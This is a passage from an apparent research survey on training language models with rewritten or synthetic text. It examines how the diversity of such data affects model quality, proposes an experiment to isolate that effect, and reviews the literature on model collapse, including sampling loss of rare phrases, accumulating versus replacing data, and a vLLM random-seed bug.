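Neither method copies much, and the two are nearly equal for short runs. The thesis concludes that both produce lexically diverse text. But this measure compares each text only with its source, not with the other synthetic texts, so a model that wrote the same paraphrase a hundred times would get the same score as one that wrote it once. The table shows that copying from the source doesn't explain the gap, but it can't show that the rephrasings varied as much as the EntiGraph texts.

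The more likely explanation is the difference in content between paraphrases and EntiGraph text. Suppose a book mentions in one chapter that A employed B and in another that B betrayed C. A paraphrase of either chapter won't connect those facts. EntiGraph can prompt a language model to explain how A relates to C, which produces a sentence that isn't in the book. EntiGraph text also contains a lot of interpretation. When the thesis's author and collaborators checked 150 of its sentences by hand, they judged 53 percent to be subjective and found support in the source for 94 percent of the others.

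The thesis turns this idea into a small mathematical model. The source contains V entities, and each directly states a relation between any two of them with probability p = λ/V, so an entity has about λ stated relations. A trained model knows exactly the relations it has read. Each step of generation picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated relations connects them, writes out the link. After t steps, the share of known relations is approximately

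p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

C is the share of pairs that some chain connects. The other pairs can never become known. The sum runs over groups of pairs, μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k, and a_k is how fast that group fills in. The formula rises linearly at first, then by a constant amount per doubling, and finally levels off. It fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy closely.

The ceiling can be worked out from λ alone:

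C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

With two stated relations per entity, ρ is about 0.20 and C about 0.63, so the generator can eventually connect about 63 percent of the pairs. Text with richer content would also reach a plateau, but later and at a higher level. In this model, more varied wording would not help, because reading a relation once is enough to know it. Tang and colleagues' results contradict that assumption, since their model needed hundreds of restatements per passage. Real models seem to benefit from variety in both content and wording.

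### Does more varied text train better models?

If low diversity limits the gains, datasets with more varied wording should generally produce better models. To test this, we can use the table, which shows Nguyen and colleagues' bigram ranking of the datasets beside the average score on 22 tests. "Extracted knowledge" is NVIDIA's name for summaries of the facts in a page.

| Added to filtered web pages | Distinct bigrams, equal numbers of documents | 1B model | 3B model | 3B model, 40% rewritten |
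|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues' rewrites | more | 0.299 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rephrasings | more | 0.285 | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| NVIDIA's extracted knowledge | fewer | 0.295 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

The team's own rewrites had the most or nearly the most distinct bigrams and produced the best or equal best model in every column. The other two rows don't show such a simple link between variety and performance. At 1B, extracted knowledge beat the more varied Wikipedia-style text by 1.0 point. At 3B, it led by 0.4 points, but when the team lowered the share of rewritten text to 40 percent, the Wikipedia-style text led by 0.4.

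Other differences could explain this. NVIDIA extracted knowledge from high-quality pages but rephrased lower-quality ones, so the less varied dataset had better sources. It was also much smaller, at 2.7 billion tokens for the 1B model against 7.2 billion, so the model saw its text more times and still did better. The Wikipedia-style text had a clear lead in bigrams only when the samples had equal numbers of documents. The score differences are mostly under a point, so the reversal at 3B may be partly chance.

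### Experiments that vary diversity on purpose

Finished datasets always differ in more than diversity, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. A few teams have instead varied diversity deliberately, but none did so with rewritten web pages.

Tang and colleagues came closest in their tests on the Wikipedia passages. They generated about 22 million tokens with each of seven prompts and trained a separate model on each set. The accuracies ranged from 79.0 to 85.5 percent and averaged 83.2. A model trained on an equal mixture of all seven sets, with the same total number of tokens, reached 87.7 percent. Because the same rewriter restated the same passages in every case, the advantage over the average must come from combining the prompts. More prompts didn't always help, however. A mixture of two reached 88.2 percent on these passages, although it did slightly worse than all seven on the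 collection of books.

Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, an earlier method that trains a rewriter with reinforcement learning. The reward is how well a model answers questions after training on the rewriter's output. SEAL's text did well in small amounts but reached only 74.2 percent at 120 million tokens, and it was by far the least varied on all four of the team's diversity measures. SEAL starts from a prompt that asks for the implications of a passage. The team's own implications prompt, without reinforcement learning, reached 85.5 percent with 22 million tokens. Both methods used the same base model and a similar format, so the diversity lost in reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of SEAL's early plateau. This is the best evidence that low diversity can make gains level off early. But 22 million tokens is roughly 600 rewrites per passage, while web pipelines usually rewrite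 a page one to five times.

For pretraining from scratch, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, varied the diversity of text that models wrote from a list of topics. They collected 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and mixed the generated text with 34 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. Their models had 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Four changes affected the results:

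- Drawing on 300,000 topics generally worked better than drawing on 100,000.
- Writing more texts about each topic helped up to a point, after which scores leveled off or fell.
- Asking for several styles and a particular kind of reader improved both the measured diversity and the scores.
- Mixing text from four different models helped slightly.

The usual diversity metrics, including the unique n-gram ratio, either barely changed across these datasets or disagreed with one another, so Chen and colleagues designed their own metric. A language model sorts ten randomly chosen texts into groups by topic, style and similar traits. Each sample's score is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, and the final score is the average over 5,000 samples. Five pairs score 5 / 2 = 2.5, while two groups of five score 2 / 5 = 0.4. The final score rose and fell with the trained models'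 accuracy.

In the topic comparison, the less diverse datasets were often also repeated more during training, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of diversity. The team trained on about 4.5 billion tokens from each dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so the model read the smallest (0.58 billion tokens) almost eight times and the largest about once. Repetition can't explain everything, though, because the datasets with 30 texts per topic were repeated least and still didn't do better than those with fewer texts per topic. New text about an old topic therefore also seems to lose its value.

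A much smaller experiment shows most clearly how variety affects learning over time. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, replaced language with sequences of 50 abstract tokens. Each of their 100 "facts" is a pair of tokens that belong together, like a name and a birthplace. Ten templates supply the surrounding tokens, much as a rewriting prompt supplies a style. The researchers showed the model each fact in one to nine templates during training, then tested whether it could recall the fact in a template that was new for that fact.

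Facts that appeared in more templates took longer to learn. An intermediate number of templates worked best in short training runs, but models trained on many templates overtook the others in longer runs. When facts appeared in only one or two templates, some models never learned to recall them in other templates, no matter how long they trained. By swapping parts between models, Behnia and colleagues showed that the small model could store a solution that worked in every template, but that training on uniform data didn't produce it.

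This is what one would expect if uniform rewrites help early in training and varied ones help later. It doesn't match BeyondWeb exactly, because BeyondWeb led from early in training, while the varied data in the toy experiment started behind. The toy models had only four layers and a vocabulary of three ordinary tokens. The experiment also varies how many ways a model sees the same fact. Rewriting one page in five styles increases that number, but rewriting five pages in one style doesn't.

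Among the studies here, only Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, changed an n-gram metric directly. From 2.4 billion words of French, mostly written by people, they selected sentences that raised the entropy of single words. They compared each selection with a random sample of about the same size. The entropy was about 7.6 in the random samples and between 8.2 and 8.5 in the selected ones. They then trained ModernBERT models, which learn to fill in missing words and are used mainly to classify text, all with the same computing budget.

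After the usual fine-tuning on six French tasks, models pretrained on the diverse and random samples did about equally well. A difference appeared when the team froze the pretrained models and trained only a small classifier on top. On a task that labels the words in hotel booking requests, models pretrained on the diverse samples scored 61.5 percent, against 51.9 for the random samples, with about 150 million words of text, and 61.7 against 59.7 with about 240 million. With 400 million words, they scored 1.2 points lower. Estève and colleagues show frozen-model results only for the two tasks with marked improvements, so the typical gain must be smaller.

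The most diverse training set overall, with 400 million words, had the smallest advantage. Higher entropy in a corpus therefore doesn't reliably produce a better model, even without rewriting. The result also doesn't apply directly to rewritten data, because these models don't generate text and the varied sentences were still ordinary human writing.

### An experiment that would isolate diversity

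The most useful experiment would combine Tang and colleagues' comparison of prompts with the matched training budgets of Yang, Zhang and colleagues. It would use one rewriter and four prompts, and train 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. Every run would share the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web pages. The other 100 billion would be rewrites, roughly 140 million of them at about 700 tokens each.

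Four runs would each use a different prompt, and a fifth would combine a random quarter of the rewrites from each. On average, the mixed rewrites would match those of the four single-prompt runs taken together in length, accuracy and source quality. If the mixed run beat the average of the other four, the gain could only come from combining the prompts. Comparing it with just one of them wouldn't be enough, because some prompts are more useful than others.

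To separate the effect of diversity from that of repeated facts, the researchers would do all five runs twice, once with 35 million pages rewritten four times each and once with 140 million pages rewritten once each. Two more runs would serve as baselines. One would use only filtered web pages, and the other would use pages in which a model had corrected errors and removed clutter but changed nothing else.

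The four explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the shrinking gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Low diversity | The lead of the single-prompt models levels off, while the lead of the mixed-prompt model keeps growing on the same pages. |
| Repeated facts | All the leads level off with 35 million pages and keep growing with 140 million. |
| Familiar formats | The leads are largest on tests that resemble the prompts, and shrink after the same fine-tuning on questions and answers. |
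| Cleaner text | The lightly corrected pages produce most of the gain from the start. |

The researchers would need to test the models at regular intervals, because a single final score can't show whether a lead keeps growing. The single-style curves in DatologyAI's experiments leveled off within 180 billion tokens for the 3B and 8B models, so 200 billion tokens should be enough. Some tests should use formats unlike any the prompts produce, and others should measure how well the models predict human writing. The researchers would also need to measure pooled bigram counts and entropy for each complete training set. If the four prompts barely changed those numbers, the experiment would have varied the formats without varying the wording much.

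A large laboratory could manage the computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report 11,000 hours on Google's TPU chips for a 3B run of this length, so the 12 runs would take about 132,000 hours. Generating the rewrites would take less. The mixed runs can reuse text from the others, which leaves about 800 billion tokens to generate, or about 24,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips at the FinePhrase project's rate. The differences would probably be around a point, and repeated runs in that project differed by up to half a point, so at least the mixed-prompt runs and the best single-prompt runs would need repeating with new random seeds.

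## Is training on rewritten text a case of model collapse?

One round of rewriting isn't model collapse in the original sense, where models learn from the output of earlier models, round after round, until they lose the rare parts of human writing. A rewriter works from an existing page, and developers usually mix its output with original text. But rewriting can lose some of the same variety, and the distinction weakens when models also wrote the crawled pages.

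### How rare patterns drop out

Collapse can start simply because every training set is a limited sample. Suppose a phrase has a probability of one in a million, and a training set consists of a million independent draws from human writing. The chance that every draw misses the phrase is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

So a model trained on that set has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the phrase. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) analyzes an idealized model that learns the exact frequencies in its sample and then generates a sample of the same size for the next model. If the phrase appeared twice in the first sample, the model uses it at a rate of two in a million, and the next sample has about a 14 percent chance of not containing it. Once a sample lacks the phrase, no later model can produce it.

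The table follows two phrases through a chain of such samples, starting with the human-written one.

| Samples so far | Chance of having lost a phrase with probability 1 in a million | Chance of having lost a phrase with probability 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The average frequency of such phrases doesn't change, so those that remain become more common. After ten samples, the 16 percent of one-in-a-million phrases that remain are on average about six times as frequent as at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

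Real training sets contain trillions of tokens, so a one-in-a-million phrase appears in them millions of times, and the phrases at risk are far rarer. Unlike a model that only stores counts, a real model can give some probability to a phrase it has never seen, which slows the loss of rare phrases. But sampling settings such as top-p remove the least likely tokens in every round, which speeds it up.

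### The first experiments

Work that Shumailov and colleagues first released in 2023 included a test on a real language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every 64-token passage in that set for another 64 tokens, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real test text (lower is better) rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. It was 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations kept most of what the first had learned.

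Most of the output became more predictable to the first model, but a growing share was text the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the team added a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

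The team generated text with beam search, which keeps only the few most likely continuations at each step and so avoids unusual wording. The results therefore reflect diversity lost to both limited sampling and beam search.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M for six generations on three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. They trained the first generation on human text and each later one, starting from a fresh copy of the base model, only on the previous generation's output. They cut texts to fixed lengths before counting n-grams. In the table, all values are percentages. Distinct-3 is the unique trigram ratio, sentence structure is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences, and meaning is the average distance between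 sentence embeddings.

| Task and writer | Distinct-3 | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, people | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| News summaries, generation 1 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| News summaries, generation 6 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts, people | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| Abstracts, generation 1 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, generation 6 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
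| Stories, people | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Stories, generation 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Stories, generation 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Distinct-3 fell by 39 to 61 percent between the human texts and the sixth generation, while the measure of diversity in meaning fell by at most 8 percent. Sentence structure became much more uniform in the news summaries and stories but not in the abstracts. Repeated training reduced the variety of the models' style much more than the variety of their content.

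For stories, most of the drop came before any model had trained on synthetic text. Distinct-3 fell 32 points, 26 of them between the human stories and the output of the first-generation model, which had trained on human stories. That 26-point gap reflects the small model's limited range and the sampling settings. For news summaries, most of the loss came in later generations. That task used the study's strictest sampling settings (temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.1), which remove some unusual wording again in every round.

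Two variations on the story task are relevant to how developers prepare data. Discarding the 20 percent of synthetic texts that a grammar classifier scored lowest clearly worsened the loss of variety, probably because such a filter favors ordinary sentences. Adding new human stories in each round helped only a little, though they made up roughly a fifth of the training text. Shumailov and colleagues had found that a smaller share of original text prevented most of the damage, but they measured how well models predicted real text, not variety.

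### Does keeping the human text prevent it?

In the main runs of both experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier training text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it, or adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple stories, and then on successive generations of output. Test loss rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

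A simple linear model explains the difference. Each new batch of synthetic data carries some random error. If the batch replaces the old data, its error adds in full to the errors already there, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. If the batch is added to the old data, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so it shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the expected squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

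The middle column of the next table shows a third case, in which synthetic text replaces all earlier data but grows to the same size as the accumulated set. All values are multiples of the first model's squared error.

| Rounds | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Adding more synthetic text slows the growth in error, but the growth stops only if the original data is kept. The language experiments showed the same pattern. Models trained on a growing, fully synthetic set still got worse, but more slowly.

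These results are weaker evidence about human text than they first appear, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was already synthetic. It was also simple enough for a tiny model to imitate well. Average test loss can also hide the disappearance of rare features. In a parallel experiment with images of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces. Test error in that experiment also rose slowly, even with accumulated data.

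Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion: as little as 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse. The claim comes from a theory of linear regression, in which a model with d parameters learns from n examples. When n is much larger than d, the test error in the simplest case is approximately

error ≈ σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p² · c².

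The floor is very low when the synthetic share is small. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1 percent share gives a floor of 0.0001, which matters only once there are about 10,000 examples per parameter. A one-third share gives a floor of 0.11, which matters from about nine examples per parameter. In this theory, 1 percent synthetic data limits how much a model can improve with more data but doesn't ruin it.

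The theory also defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. If the test consists of exam questions, ordinary web pages would count as synthetic too, and question-and-answer rewrites might be closer to the "real" distribution. The important unknown for a rewriting pipeline is therefore c², which rewriting could increase or decrease.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and regenerated stories. Synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data, but they didn't observe the plateau they expected in that test. The original stories again came from a language model.

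### What researchers mean by collapse

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing over many rounds, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps helping within one round. An error that settles at 1.64 times its starting value has stopped growing, but it could still be too high by a stricter standard.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made this ambiguity their main subject in *Position*. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: the loss of rare data, the loss or blending of whole categories, variance shrinking to zero, or the appearance of invented data. The eighth is a change in how performance improves with more data.

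In their best example, two teams interpreted the same figure in opposite ways. An image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which nobody does with the web. They expect average performance to hold up but rare data to disappear at an unknown rate. Two of them, including Schaeffer, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they aren't neutral in this dispute. But their forecast matches the face experiment, where small details deteriorated much more than the overall result.

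They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the idealized sampling model. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the sample size, and with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This estimate is for the final stage, when only one pattern is left. In the same sampling model, the rarest patterns start to vanish with the first sample, as the table of lost phrases shows.

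Later papers have not settled the definition of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes that collapse occurs if, after enough rounds of training, the final model almost certainly lies at least some fixed distance from the truth, however large each sample is. It defines collapse by probability because a developer trains only one chain of models, so an average over many imaginary chains has little practical value. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still says the field lacks a general definition. Papers also disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that it takes more than earlier work had implied.

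### How one round of rewriting differs

A rewriter restates a page, so a rare fact can survive even if the model never learned it. The model that rewrote the intercooler page had probably seen that product rarely, if ever, yet both of its rewrites kept the name and the 35 percent figure. A fact's risk of disappearing in rewriting depends mainly on how often the rewriter drops or garbles details, whereas in the sampling model a pattern's risk depends on how rare it is.

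Unusual wording such as "Bolts in stock location" is less likely to survive, because the prompt instructs the model to replace it. One round of rewriting therefore probably resembles the pattern Guo and colleagues found, in which wording loses variety faster than content, but the loss doesn't compound as it does over repeated rounds.

Developers also don't usually train the rewriter on its own output, and they keep original text in the training mix. Niklaus and colleagues cite the second point to defend FinePhrase against concerns about collapse, and they add that every document in it restates a source page. However, the original text in a mix doesn't always include the pages that the model rewrote. In Nguyen and colleagues' mix, most of the rewrites came from pages that the quality filter would have rejected, so if the rewriter dropped a fact from one of those pages, the original wasn't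 in the training set to supply it. The rewrite still adds information, because without rewriting the filter would have removed the whole page.

A loop can also form across several developers. Yu and Xiong used a Qwen model to rewrite text, and the DatologyAI team lists an earlier Qwen model among those whose developers reported using or benefiting from rewriting. Such a rewriter may already have learned some of its style from other models' rewrites. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there is little research on the long-term effects of models learning from each other.

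### A large test of one round

Kang and colleagues ran the most extensive published test of whether a single round of synthetic data harms pretraining. They trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted mostly human-written text. They then fitted a formula to about 700 runs:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. Kang and colleagues fitted E, A, B and the two exponents separately for each mixture of web and synthetic text.

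Every mixture of web text and synthetic text had a lower projected final loss than unfiltered web text alone, and the mixture of one-third encyclopedia-style rewrites and two-thirds web text had the lowest. This contradicts the strongest version of collapse theory, in which any synthetic data must eventually limit a model's performance. However, much of this advantage, like much of the reported speedup in training, may come from cleaning noisy pages.

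In the actual runs, models trained only on textbook-style text generated from scratch had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than web text. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with collapse theory. However, a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, though its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew.

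The textbook result may have a simpler explanation. Textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages read very differently from the books, patents and film subtitles in the test data. A model trained only on those chapters would predict the test data badly even if the chapters were perfectly varied. That would be a mismatch between training and test data, with no compounding over generations, though it still counts as collapse under the broad definition Dohmatob and colleagues use.

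The projections to very large scales need caution. Kang and colleagues checked the formula just outside the range they had fitted and found small errors of 0.41 percent at 200 billion tokens and 0.30 percent at 3 billion parameters. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters, 40 times the data and about 130 times the parameters of any of their runs.

The final loss is even more uncertain because it is the value the curve approaches as the token budget goes to infinity. For a fixed model size, with D in billions of tokens, a curve with B = 2.00, β = 0.20 and E = 2.00 agrees to within about 0.4 percent with one that has B = 1.89, β = 0.22 and E = 2.11 at every budget from 1 to 100 billion tokens. Yet their final losses, E, differ by more than 5 percent. Small errors in the measured losses could therefore change how the mixtures rank by final loss.

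The joint fit projects a lower final loss for textbooks alone than for web text, even though textbooks alone did clearly worse in the runs. A result that reverses only at untested sizes is weak evidence in either direction. The measured runs are better evidence, and in them mixing rewritten text with web text caused no visible damage. Kang and colleagues did not test further generations.

### When models wrote the pages

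Source pages protect against model collapse only if people wrote them. If a model wrote a page, its rewrite is second-generation synthetic text, and the "original" half of the training mix also contains synthetic text.

Suppose models wrote 30 percent of the pages in a crawl, and a developer samples evenly from the whole crawl to build a training set that is half original pages and half rewrites. The training text would then be 35 percent human-written pages, 35 percent rewrites of human-written pages, 15 percent model-written pages, and 15 percent rewrites of model-written pages. The developer would describe the mix as half original, but people would have directly written only about a third of it.

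Quality filtering could raise the share of model-written pages above that in the crawl, since the classifier in Yu and Xiong's example ranked a rewritten page far above its human original. Guo and colleagues saw a related effect when their grammar filter sped up the loss of variety.

None of the collapse papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed here measures how much new web text was written by models. The nearest figure in them dates from February 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as about a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. Most of those words presumably went into private conversations rather than onto the web, and the figure doesn't include other companies' models.

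The share of model text is hard to measure because doing so requires telling it from human text. In 2023, Guo and colleagues considered reliable detection impossible and gave this as one reason they couldn't build a realistic web experiment. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that earlier studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabeled corpus is contaminated.

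Developers can avoid much of the problem by using old crawls. DCLM contains only pages collected before 2023, almost all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its pages are mostly safe sources for rewriting. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading laboratories already have such data. But old pages don't contain facts about later events. Those facts must come from newer pages, which may contain the most model-written text.

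### What n-gram metrics would show over several rounds

N-gram metrics can detect a steady loss of rare wording, as the distinct-3 scores of Guo and colleagues show. The scores must be compared with those of a human sample of the same size, because even a human sample misses many rare phrases. Suppose 500,000 phrases each have a probability of one in a million. A million draws from human writing would contain about 316,000 of them, and a million draws from a model that had learned that sample exactly would contain about 234,000. The model's sample has 53 percent fewer phrases than the full list, but the model caused only the 26 percent drop from the human sample.

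A falling score isn't enough to identify the cause, though. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one very fast collapse to vLLM, the program they used to run language models and generate text for several rounds of fine-tuning. If a user sets one random seed for a whole batch, vLLM gives every request the same random numbers at the same position, so it picks the same unlikely words in unrelated texts. If the user keeps that seed in the next round, vLLM picks those words again, by a larger margin.

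The share of distinct 4-grams in the output of a 1.6-billion-parameter model fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when all requests in all generations used the same seed. It stayed at about 0.999 when each request had its own seed. Liu and Han also examined data released with a published collapse experiment. In one generation, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Using the same seed for all requests would produce about that much repetition, although a model might also have repeated itself for other reasons. Liu and Han did not check which other reports of rapid collapse have the same problem.

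Their results also show when a high score is misleading. Each row describes text from the third generation.

| Model and seeds | Distinct 4-gram ratio | What other measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2, one seed throughout | 0.15 | One phrase appeared in every text |
| The same model, with a separate seed for each new text | 0.82 | The phrase still appeared in 46% of texts |
| StableLM 2, separate seeds throughout | 0.998 | The commonest 4-gram appeared in 0.9% of texts |
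| Granite 3.3, separate seeds throughout | near 1 | 93% of texts contained long runs of symbols |

Nearly half the texts shared a phrase, though the n-gram ratio of 0.82 suggests only a modest loss of diversity. The share of documents containing the most common 4-gram detects this kind of template much better. Granite's output had become meaningless, but the n-gram ratio scored it as fully diverse because every text still differed from the others. Perplexity under a separate language model detected that failure.

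The seed problem could affect even one round of rewriting. Before any fine-tuning, 6 to 9 percent of the texts that five models wrote with a shared seed began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3 percent with separate seeds. The effect would probably be smaller in rewrites because the source page limits the rewriter's choices. The fast loss over generations also didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7, the setting Kang and colleagues used for their rewrites. A developer can rule out the seed problem by giving every page its own seed.

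Perplexity also needs careful reading, because its meaning depends on which model computes it and on which text. In the story experiment, perplexity fell with each generation, from 14.1 in the first to 2.7 in the sixth, and the n-gram scores fell too. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models were overfitting to increasingly uniform text. A developer who looked only at perplexity might have concluded that the models were improving.
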